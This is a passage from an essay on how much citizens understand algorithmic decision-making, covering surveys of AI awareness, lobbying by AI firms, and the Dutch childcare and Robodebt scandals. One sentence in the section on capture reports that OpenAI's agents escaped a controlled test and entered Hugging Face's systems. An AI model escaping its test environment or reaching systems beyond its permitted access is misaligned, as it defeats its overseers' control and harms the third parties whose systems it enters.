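The Rotterdam case supports the reply on procedures. Residents could ask whether the city told people about the score, whether it checked the model for bias, and whether elected politicians or civil servants chose its inputs. Once somebody has found the answers, a resident can understand them in a few minutes without knowing what a decision tree is. The city's audit office supplied some of these answers in 2021. But a city could follow every procedure and still use a model that is barely better than chance.

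Results are harder to judge than they look. If investigators found fewer cases of fraud one year, fewer people might have cheated, or the model might have sent investigators to the wrong homes. A resident could easily understand the city's claim that its model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection, but she couldn't check it without knowing what random investigations would have found. She would also need the missing error rates for each group to judge whether the model was fair.

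Missing records were a bigger obstacle than complexity for this part of the problem. The council could have ordered the city to investigate some randomly chosen recipients each year and publish the results alongside those for people the model had picked. If the model works at all, random checks would fall on honest people slightly more often than checks based on the model. But the results would fit in a short table that most residents could read, and the city would need the same figures to know whether its model worked.

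## How much do people know about the algorithms that decide about them?

A table of error rates is no use to residents who don't know that their city scores people, and most of those under investigation in Rotterdam don't know this. Surveys can show how common such ignorance is elsewhere, but surveys of what people know about AI measure several different things.

### What the questions measure

Suppose a benefit office uses a model to score a woman's claim. She has probably heard of AI, but she may not know that the office uses it. Even if she knew about the score, she might be wrong about which facts raise it, or say she understands how it works when she doesn't. Researchers test each of these with a separate type of question.

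| What researchers want to know | Typical question | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has she heard of AI? | How much have you heard or read about AI? | She may be thinking only of chatbots or films |
| Does she know that a particular decision involves AI? | Before today, had you heard of AI for assessing benefit claims? | The question itself tells her, and she may say she already knew |
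| Can she get the facts right? | Which of these uses AI? | She may guess |
| Does she think she understands it? | Could you explain what AI is? | Nobody checks the explanation |

Overclaiming, or saying one has heard of something one hasn't, distorts survey results most when few people have heard of it. Suppose 10 per cent of people have heard of a use of AI, and 9 per cent of the others say they have. The researchers would then report about 18 per cent awareness, nearly double the true figure. People can also understate what they know. A claimant may know that "the computer" picks cases for checking but say no to a question about AI, because she doesn't think of it as AI.

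### Nearly everyone has heard of AI

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of these, 96 per cent had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48 per cent had heard a lot, compared with 26 per cent in 2022. Pew removed a short introduction to the question in 2026, so the latest figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

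The UK figure is almost the same. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97 per cent were at least aware of AI. Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) report in *AI Skills for Life and Work* that 97 per cent of 1,189 UK adults surveyed in early 2024 had already heard of AI. Because almost everyone says yes to this question, it can't show who knows more or whether knowledge is still growing.

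Knowing that someone has heard "a lot" about AI doesn't tell us what they have heard about. Gottfried and colleagues asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, including films like *The Terminator*. No answer given by at least 3 per cent of people was about benefits, credit, hiring or policing. This suggests that people who have heard "a lot" about AI may have heard mostly about chatbots, though they could still be aware of those other uses, since the question asked only for their first thought.

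Questions about using AI have a similar limitation. The Office for National Statistics surveyed 3,510 people in Great Britain in June 2026, and 33 per cent said they had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months. A man whose bank had rejected his loan application because of a model's score could truthfully say the same. Respondents first read a definition of AI with six examples, including virtual assistants, shopping recommendations and self-driving vehicles, but none involved an office deciding what someone was entitled to.

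European surveys also tend to ask people about their own use of AI. The European Commission's *92% of Europeans think protecting children online is a priority* gives first results from the 2026 Eurobarometer on digital policy, whose AI questions focused on what stops people from using it. In that survey, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*, 39 per cent cited privacy or data protection as a barrier to using AI more. A separate European panel survey, which the data archive network CESSDA summarises, found widespread awareness of AI but limited confidence and practical use. Neither result shows whether Europeans know when an institution is using AI to make a decision about them.

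### Facebook feeds and spam filters

Research on algorithm awareness began largely with social media. Algorithm awareness means knowing that an automated system is involved in a decision and roughly what it does. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. They then showed each participant the posts Facebook had left out. Some participants had blamed their friends for the missing posts and concluded that the friendship wasn't very close.

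With only 40 participants, the study can't show how common this was among Facebook users. But the interviews had an advantage over most surveys, because people described how they thought the feed worked before the researchers revealed the algorithm. They also show that people can use a system regularly for years without learning that it makes choices for them. Users see only the posts the algorithm selects and have nothing to compare them with.

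Gran, Booth and Bucher surveyed about 1,600 people in Norway for *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021), asking them to rate their awareness of the algorithms behind online recommendations, adverts and other content. About 41 per cent said they had no awareness and another 21 per cent said it was low, although Norway is one of the world's most digitised countries. True awareness may have been even lower, because the question told people that these algorithms exist, which makes it harder to admit to knowing nothing about them.

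Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese developed a more detailed measure, the algorithmic media content awareness scale (AMCA), in *Is This Recommended by an Algorithm?* (2021). Its 13 statements cover how algorithms on platforms such as Netflix, Facebook and YouTube filter content, make decisions automatically and respond to what users do, and what ethical problems they raise. People rate how aware they are of each, from "not at all" to "completely". The scale can distinguish someone who knows that Netflix filters films from someone who also knows that her own viewing affects the filter. But all the statements are true, so a person who claims complete awareness of all 13 gets the top score. Adding a few plausible but false statements would reveal some of the overclaiming.

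Kennedy, Tyson and Saks of Pew tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), they gave 11,004 US adults a six-question quiz on recognising AI in daily life. Thirty per cent got all six right. Sixty-eight per cent recognised the use of AI in wearable fitness trackers, the best-known example, and 51 per cent recognised it in spam filters, the least known.

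Guessing inflates scores like these. If a question has four options and everyone who doesn't know the answer picks one at random, a result of 51 per cent means about 35 per cent knew the answer and 16 per cent guessed correctly. If some people admit they aren't sure, the share who knew is closer to 51 per cent. The quiz also covered only everyday products and services, so someone could get a perfect score without having heard of a benefit office using AI.

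### Driverless cars are better known than benefit models

The best evidence on decisions by institutions comes from two surveys that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, both British research bodies, ran together. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covers the first, which surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. Respondents read a definition of AI and then answered the question "Before today, had you heard of the use of AI technologies for...", which ended with a particular use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers the second, which surveyed 3,513 UK adults in October and November 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* says the second survey followed the same question order.

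| Use of AI | Had heard of it, 2022 | Had heard of it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone by facial recognition | 93% | not asked |
| Driverless cars | 92% | 93% |
| Robotic vacuum cleaners | 89% | not asked |
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | not asked | 61% |
| Assessing job applicants | 35% | not asked |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 35% | 24% |
| Robotic care assistants | 32% | 24% |
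| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 19% | 18% |

About five times as many people in Britain had heard of driverless cars as had heard of AI in welfare assessment, even though hardly anyone had used a driverless car and AI was already being used to assess welfare. People seem to learn about a use of AI by seeing it at work or from news coverage. The Alan Turing Institute cites an earlier British study that found a similar pattern. People knew about recommendation systems and about robots from the media, but few knew that AI could help decide who gets priority for social housing.

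Policing is an exception among the public uses. In 2024, 90 per cent had heard of facial recognition in policing, which the media have covered heavily. But King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* found significant gaps in people's knowledge of how little regulation there was, based on a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 UK adults. People who wrongly believe that strict rules already exist have less reason to demand them.

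The figure for loans fell by 11 percentage points in two years, but it seems unlikely that so many people forgot about credit models. Chance can't easily explain the fall either, because about 2,000 people answered the question in 2022 and all 3,513 respondents did in 2024. The surveys used different panels, definitions of AI and somewhat different samples, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns against treating comparisons between them as conclusive. A change of about ten points between such surveys is therefore weak evidence that the public has learned or forgotten anything. The gap between 18 and 93 per cent is far too large for such differences to explain.

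These surveys also show how easily people form an opinion about something they have just discovered. In 2024, 59 per cent of adults were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, but only 18 per cent said they had heard of it before. At least 41 per cent were therefore concerned about a use they didn't report having heard of before the survey. Their concern may be reasonable, but the survey brought the subject to their attention, so we can infer little from it about how much pressure officials face from a public that hasn't been told.

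A broader question can make people seem much better informed. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) surveyed 4,947 UK adults online that summer and asked how often public services such as schools, hospitals or courts used AI. It found that 53 per cent thought they did so at least sometimes, 24 per cent hardly ever or never, and 23 per cent weren't sure. Someone who assumes that AI is everywhere can answer "sometimes" without knowing of a single example. Because the question covers thousands of organisations, it also has no clear right answer, so nobody can tell how many of the 53 per cent were guessing.

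### Saying that one understands

In surveys by British researchers, the share of people who say they can fully explain AI is small but seems to be growing. According to the Alan Turing Institute, it was 10 per cent in a 2017 survey and 13 per cent in 2022. In early 2024, Fenton and colleagues found that 17 per cent said they could explain AI in detail and 63 per cent said they could partly. The trend is uncertain because the surveys were worded differently, but the UK Government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* also reported rising self-assessed understanding in 2023, including among older people.

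People seem able to explain AI "partly" without knowing much about it. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 71 per cent of people said they knew only a little or nothing about how data is used to train AI systems, and 6 per cent said they knew a great deal. Training on data distinguishes a model like Rotterdam's from a list of rules written by officials. If 80 per cent of people could explain AI at least partly, many of them must have left out training. DSIT notes that its figures may be biased because people reported their own knowledge, and people generally overrate how well they understand things.

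A good explanation of AI in general would not tell a claimant much about her own case. She could know how engineers train a language model and not know that her housing costs raise her fraud score. Another claimant might be unable to define AI but know from a welfare adviser which missing document tends to trigger an investigation. The first claimant would score higher on a survey of general understanding, although the second has more useful knowledge.

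### Age, education and exposure

Older people usually report knowing less. In the 2022 survey, 69 per cent of people aged 75 and over had heard of facial recognition for unlocking phones, compared with 95 per cent of younger adults. The gap was smaller for its use at border control, which 61 per cent of the older group and 72 per cent of the younger group had heard of. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 34 per cent of people aged 55 and over weren't sure how often public services used AI, compared with 12 per cent of those aged 18 to 34.

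Part of the age gap may come from older people being more willing to say "don't know" when a younger person who knows no more would guess. But older people probably also have fewer chances to learn about AI by using it. The Office for National Statistics found that 66 per cent of people aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 16 to 29.

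More educated people also do better on factual questions. In Pew's 2023 quiz, 53 per cent of people with a postgraduate degree got all six answers right, compared with 14 per cent of those with a high-school education or less. Overclaiming can't explain this gap, although educated people may also be better at eliminating wrong answers. DSIT found that women, older people, people without degrees and people in lower-status occupations were less likely to say they knew how data is used to train AI. Because people assessed their own knowledge, these results could partly reflect differences in confidence.

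People learn about a system from exposure to it only if they can tell it is there. Someone who unlocks a phone with her face notices that the phone recognises her, but a rejected job applicant gets the same email whether a person or a model turned her down. In the 2022 survey, 81 per cent of people reported some or a lot of experience with targeted adverts for consumer products, but only 11 per cent reported it for AI that assesses welfare eligibility. The second figure is hard to interpret because some people may have been assessed by a model without knowing it, while others may have meant only that they had claimed benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute dropped the question for most uses of AI in 2024 because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had experienced them.

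It is unclear whether the people most subject to a system know the most about it. Claimants have more at stake and may hear about a model from an adviser or another claimant, so Downs's argument gives some reason to expect them to know more than other people. But claimants with little education may know less, if the pattern in Pew's quiz applies to welfare systems too. In Rotterdam, having a lot at stake wasn't enough to ensure that claimants knew about the model.

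Existing data could help answer part of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute recruited extra people on low incomes, 1,319 in all, and made the survey data public. The samples should be large enough to detect a gap of about 4 percentage points between their awareness of welfare assessment and that of the other 2,194 respondents. But low income is only a rough proxy for claiming benefits, and many claims never go through a model. A more direct comparison would need records of whose cases a model had scored.

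### What nobody has tested

These surveys provide almost no evidence on whether people know the total effects of a system, such as how many people it flags and how often it is wrong. Researchers would struggle to write test questions on this, because each question needs a right answer and the figures may not be available, as in Rotterdam.

Researchers have also mostly asked what people would like to be able to do, rather than testing what they can do. In the 2024 survey, 65 per cent said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. That figure does not show how many of them could find the right form, meet the deadline and identify a mistake worth appealing.

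### A test for awareness, comprehension and contesting a decision

Researchers could measure these abilities separately by working with an office that knows which cases its model has scored. They might recruit 1,000 claimants whose cases the model scored and 1,000 similar claimants whose cases staff handled without it. Interviewers would first ask an open question about how the office decided whom to check, without mentioning AI. They would then ask directly whether a computer-generated score played a part.

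The second group shows how many people say yes without real knowledge. Suppose 30 per cent of scored claimants say yes, but so do 20 per cent of those whom the model never scored. If *H* is the first share and *F* the second, the share of scored claimants who really knew is roughly

(*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

which here is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. The formula assumes that people who don't know are equally likely to say yes in both groups. This is more plausible if the claimants are similar and have dealt with the same office.

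To test comprehension, the researchers would first tell everyone that the model exists, so that people who hadn't known about it could still be tested. They would then describe pairs of invented claimants who differed in one fact, such as age or having children, and ask which one the model would score higher, or whether it would score both the same. The researchers could check the answers by running the model. With three options and nine pairs, a person who guesses will get three right on average, so three correct answers would not be evidence of understanding. The researchers could also ask how many of every 100 people under investigation had done nothing wrong, if the office had the figures. Asking how sure people were of each answer, as in the Illinois welfare survey, would help show which errors were guesses.

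To test whether people can contest a decision, researchers would give each participant a realistic decision letter in which the office had made a mistake, such as counting the same income twice. Participants would then write a challenge, with any help they would normally use, such as the internet or a friend. Experienced welfare advisers, who didn't know anyone's earlier results, would judge whether each challenge would force the office to correct the decision. Some people who failed the comprehension test might do well here, because the mistake is in the letter, not in the model.

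Researchers could also use the letter to test whether awareness helps people contest decisions. They would send a random half of participants a version that mentions the score and lists the facts behind it, and send the rest the same letter without those lines. None of the participants could have taken the comprehension test, since everyone who took it would already know about the model. If the first group wrote more successful challenges, the extra lines would be worth adding to real letters. An audit office with legal access to the files would be well placed to run the study, because it could identify the scored claimants without relying on the benefit office to choose them.

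## Who does invest in understanding AI-driven institutions?

Auditors study benefit models for a living. So do some lobbyists, lawyers and consultants, whose employers expect the work to earn more than it costs. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies will often pay for such work when millions of citizens will not.

A rule that moved $1 billion from 100 million people to five firms would cost each person $10 and give each firm $200 million. The firms' interests are concentrated, meaning that a few parties each have a large stake, while the public's interest is diffuse, meaning that very many people each have a small one. A citizen who valued their time at $25 an hour could justify spending only 24 minutes on the rule, even if they were certain to defeat it alone. A firm could spend $1 million on analysts and lobbyists and expect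 to profit if they raised the rule's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point.

The public loses as much in total as the firms gain, so in principle it could afford to spend as much on a campaign. A $1 million campaign would cost each of 100 million people one cent. But people who don't contribute get the same protection as everyone else, and collecting the cents would cost far more than it raised. The firms have a milder version of this problem. A firm that pays for the whole campaign gets only a fifth of the benefit, but that can easily be enough to justify the cost. Olson concluded that large groups usually stay unorganised unless they can compel people to contribute or offer members something that outsiders can't get.

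George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. An established company may want more rules because they can keep out competitors.

These sums leave out much of politics. Firms often disagree with one another, and a politician may avoid a rule that almost nobody has heard of because it would anger 100 million people if they found out.

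### Changing a rule and profiting under it

A company can use its knowledge of a rule to change the rule or to make money under it. A lender that understands a draft law on credit models can ask legislators to exempt the kind it uses. If they refuse, it may be able to redesign its model so the law no longer applies. The lender does not need legislators' agreement to do this, and it keeps the whole gain. Even a small firm with no hope of influencing a legislature therefore has reason to study the rules it works under.

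Companies study other organisations' systems for the same reason. Website owners, for instance, pay consultants to work out how search engines rank pages.

Outsiders can observe companies' attempts to change rules more easily than their use of loopholes. A lobbyist has to tell officials at least part of what she knows, and the United States and the EU both publish information about lobbying. A company that profits from a loophole is better off keeping quiet about it. Lobbying registers therefore cover only part, perhaps less than half, of what companies spend on understanding government.

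They also lobby for government business as well as about rules. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, described the US government as a huge potential customer for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). A firm that wants a contract to supply a benefit office with an AI model has to learn how the office works, but it has no particular reason to share that knowledge with claimants.

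### What companies spend on lobbying

More than 500 organisations lobbied the US government on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in the same period of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by PYMNTS. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

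Lobbying spending by the companies that develop the leading AI models has risen quickly from a low base. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia used a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. These sums cover lobbying on every subject. Among other things, Anthropic lobbied on child safety online, export controls and the cost of electricity for data centres, and OpenAI lobbied on security tests for its most advanced models.

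The digital industry's declared budgets for lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from the EU Transparency Register, where companies report their own spending. La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record* (2026) gives a figure of €73 million for only the 23 largest technology companies. The register is only a rough guide, since the same article reports that complaints by two campaign groups led nine organisations to correct their entries by a total of nearly €48 million in a year.

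These lobbying budgets are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion in late 2026. A rule that changed its value by one part in a million would gain or lose its shareholders $6 million, nearly three times the lobbying spending it declared for the quarter. If lobbying reliably produced favourable rules, firms should spend far more on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about American politics in the 1970s. Perhaps lobbying works less well than its critics think, or perhaps a modest budget buys all the expertise and access a firm can use.

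Lobbying totals support the claim that firms will pay to keep track of rules that few citizens have heard of. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show that a company changed any decision, and that listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supported it.

State bills contain many such details. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI models, and its original version would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Lawmakers' choices about who may certify a model and what counts as an independent auditor could be worth a great deal to a developer, but a resident would have to read the bills closely to notice them.

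AI companies disagree on whether states should make such rules. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws in New York and California, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "I got crushed" (2026).

### The 2026 midterm elections

That disagreement shaped the industry's spending on the 2026 US congressional elections. Two networks of super PACs backed opposite sides. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

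| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Funders include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

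Counts based on federal filings are lower. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (2026) reports that CNBC found about $34 million from Leading the Future's side and $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards, but CNBC's count ended on 20 October.

Little of this money went towards telling voters about AI. The investigative group Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), and many didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Committees funded by Public First also praised or criticised President Trump depending on which voters they were addressing.

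The strategy makes sense if voters pay little attention to AI policy and the funders know it. Campaign ads can be a good source of by-product information, but these ads taught viewers hardly anything about the rules their funders wanted to influence.

In the most expensive contest, Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for a House seat. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost by 39 per cent to 35. The ads may have influenced officials who weren't on the ballot. Shortly after the first ad ran, New York's governor was reportedly considering a weaker version of Bores's bill, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, though the timing alone doesn't show that the ads were the cause.

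Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is not good evidence that its money worked better. The crypto industry's committee, Fairshake, did the same. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Winners also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

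Diffuse interests did better than Olson's argument might suggest. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, as NDTV Profit reported. But people can see a data centre and may blame it for a higher electricity bill, so they can form an opinion on it without studying policy. A clause about who may audit a credit model is much harder to notice.

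Blocking a federal law is also easier than passing one, since a bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. A company that wants no new rules can therefore benefit from access to a few well-placed legislators, even when most voters disagree with it.

Some organisations try to make the spending easier to follow. The campaign group Demand Progress built a free website that shows which candidates Leading the Future has supported or opposed, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* (2026). The site saves voters hours of reading federal filings. But it was set up to track only Leading the Future, so a voter who relied on it would miss the spending on Anthropic's side.

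### Capture or expertise?

Much of the work of regulating AI happens in consultations, where companies can far outnumber civil-society groups. At the five meetings that prepared the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package loosening its digital rules, officials heard from 114 companies and 9 civil-society organisations, according to La Notizia. In 2025, 40 per cent of the meetings held by European commissioners' private offices were with business representatives and 16 per cent were with non-governmental organisations.

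Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve it instead of the public. An analysis relayed by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre argues that the Omnibus repeats large technology companies' lobbying messages. According to Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026), the journalism cooperative Investigate Europe reported that the EU had copied lobbyists' wording into a rule allowing data centres to keep their environmental impact secret, but Brussels denied the claim.

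Officials could answer that they meet companies because companies have information that regulators need. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anyone writing rules for such tests would want to know how the agents got out, and OpenAI's engineers were in a good position to explain it. OpenAI then lobbied on security tests for advanced models. Officials couldn't draw on its expertise without hearing from a company that had a financial interest in the outcome.

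Because attendance figures fit both interpretations, it is more useful to ask what kind of knowledge a particular change required. Nobody needs an engineer to decide whether data centres should disclose their environmental impact, so if Investigate Europe is right, that case looks much more like capture. A regulator does need technical knowledge to decide what makes a security test realistic, and would probably write a worse rule if it refused to talk to developers.

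Lobbying also fails fairly often. The EU has continued to fine large technology companies despite their spending in Brussels and support from the Trump administration (Hürriyet Daily News, *From potato chips to silicon chips*, 2026). A strong version of Stigler's theory can't easily explain this, although fines under existing laws don't show who shaped later ones.

Disagreement between companies can help regulators too. If OpenAI and Anthropic want different rules, each has a reason to tell regulators what the other omitted. This helps less where the companies' interests are the same. Both want people to use more AI, so neither has much reason to argue that a benefit office should do without it. A claimants' organisation might make that argument, but it would need someone with the time to read the consultation.

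### AI tools for lobbyists and campaigners

Companies such as FiscalNote sell software that uses AI to track and summarise bills, and a general AI assistant can draft a reply to a consultation. There is little evidence so far on whether such tools increase or reduce the advantage of well-funded interests.

Cheaper analysis could help small organisations most. If studying a proposed rule costs $50,000, a civil-rights group with $300,000 a year for this work can cover six rules. If the cost falls to $5,000, it can cover 60. A large company that already studies every rule affecting it would mostly save money. The group would still lack the company's meetings with officials and inside knowledge of how the systems work, which an AI assistant can't supply.

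The advantage may also disappear if everyone uses the same tools. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that officials often treat a well-written submission as a sign that somebody cared enough to work on it. Once AI can write one in seconds, officials can learn little from it, and a flood of submissions could overwhelm an agency. The researchers also note that public participation already favours organised groups with money. Officials who can't read everything might rely more on people they know, which would favour companies with permanent lobbyists.

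Researchers could test this by comparing consultations from before and after 2023. They would need to record who replied and whose suggestions ended up in the final rule. If small organisations sent many more replies but got no more changes, the tools would have increased their output without increasing their influence.

### How outsiders exposed the Dutch and Australian scandals

Outsiders eventually found out that two governments had harmed poor people for years, even though Olson's argument suggests that nobody will pay to investigate a system that harms them.

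In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for risk, with nationality as one of the inputs, and staff checked those with high scores. But much of the harm came from a simple rule that officials and courts applied. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs could have to repay the benefit for the whole year.

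In 2014 the authority stopped paying benefits to about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up the parents' cases. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017. Members of parliament, notably Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents, and from 2018 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered more. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, almost seven years after the benefits stopped. Some parents had lost their homes by then, and compensation has since cost the state billions of euros.

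The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, required only simple division. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match and people gave no further details, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Consider a student who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits. Averaging gives her $500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 each time she claimed. She then had to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with years-old payslips.

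Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law, as a royal commission later established. People outside the government had to work this out for themselves. Volunteers in the #NotMyDebt campaign began collecting people's accounts of false debts around the start of 2017. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and other claimants didn't hear about the ruling because the tribunal kept such decisions private.

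Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then supported two test cases in the Federal Court. The agency cancelled the first woman's debt before the court could rule on it. In the second case, the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt had no lawful basis. In 2021, a judge approving a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands, and it reported in 2023.

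Rational ignorance explains little about the victims in either country, because each had a lot to gain from understanding what had happened. The average Robodebt claim was about A$4,000, a large sum for someone on benefits but much less than a contested court case would cost. The victims lacked money, legal training and access to the government's files. A class action partly solves this problem by combining many claims, which gives one law firm a stake large enough to pay for the work.

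The people who exposed the scandals only partly fit Olson's account. González Pérez had a family business at stake, and the legal-aid lawyers, members of parliament and journalists were doing their jobs. The #NotMyDebt volunteers are harder to explain. Some had received false debts themselves, but their work mostly benefited strangers.

Both cases involved large losses for identifiable people, who could compare their letters and find a lawyer. If an insurer's model overcharged 100 million customers by $10 each, no customer would find it worth suing alone, and many might never notice. Known scandals are therefore a biased sample and can't show how often a system's harms stay hidden.

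Robodebt also shows that even a simple method can go uncorrected for years. Anyone who knew about the averaging could have checked it by hand. But when the agency cancelled one woman's debt, that solved her problem, and the agency could keep sending demands to everyone else.

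## How much do citizens need to understand to hold institutions to account?

Few Australians understood how Robodebt averaged people's income, but the government still had to abandon the scheme because a few outsiders worked out what was wrong with it. If a few people can hold an institution to account on everyone else's behalf, it may not matter much that most citizens don't know how it works.

### Voting with a shortcut

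In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals about car insurance, after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. Neither major party clearly backed any of the proposals. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used a survey of voters to test whether a shortcut, meaning a cue such as an endorsement, could make up for not knowing what the proposals contained. The useful cue here was the insurance industry's position. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance and knew that insurers opposed a proposal could guess that it might help her.

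Lupia found that poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. Support for Proposition 103 differed by less than one percentage point between these groups, but by about 49 points between well-informed voters and poorly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the knowledge test gave people credit for some boxes they had left blank. If only ticked boxes are scored, the gaps are about 3 and 36 points.

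Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins ran a similar test with 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008, reported in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. Proposition 7 would have made California's utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed it again voted like those who knew basic facts about it. The researchers also asked people whether they favoured a large increase in renewable energy even if it cost more, and compared their answers with their votes. Neither knowing the basic facts nor knowing the utilities' position made people more likely to vote in line with their answers. Most people did so, including most of those who knew neither.

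This weakens the case for shortcuts, since voting like an informed person is useful only if informed people vote better. However, a supporter of renewable energy could have voted against Proposition 7 because they had good reasons to think it was a bad law, and the comparison would count that vote as a mistake.

A shortcut can also mislead. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) models a speaker advising a voter who is unsure which of two options is better. Without outside pressure on the speaker, the voter follows the advice only if she thinks the speaker may know something she doesn't and probably shares her interests. If she is wrong about either, she may choose badly. Penalties for lying, independent checks or evidence that the speaker gave something up to speak can partly replace trust. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, Lupia adds that voters need enough competing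 endorsers and an easy way to see who funds a campaign.

Kang (2003) attributes voters' confusion over ballot measures to a shortage of cues rather than to ignorance. Voters usually have even fewer cues about a city's fraud-detection model. It rarely appears on a ballot, the parties may never have taken a position on it, and the supplier's support tells voters little because any supplier would support its own product. A trade union or civil-rights group can provide a better cue, and an AI assistant may become another shortcut, but voters still need a reason to trust these sources.

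### Waiting for a complaint

Legislators can save effort similarly. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine and challenge an agency's decisions, then step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarm oversight because it lets them waste little time on agencies that are causing no trouble and get credit from the people they help.

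The sociologist Michael Schudson described a similar role for citizens in *The Good Citizen* (1998). He compared them to parents who keep an eye on small children at a swimming pool, ready to act if needed. On this view, a good citizen scans the news for signs of trouble and looks more closely only when something seems wrong.

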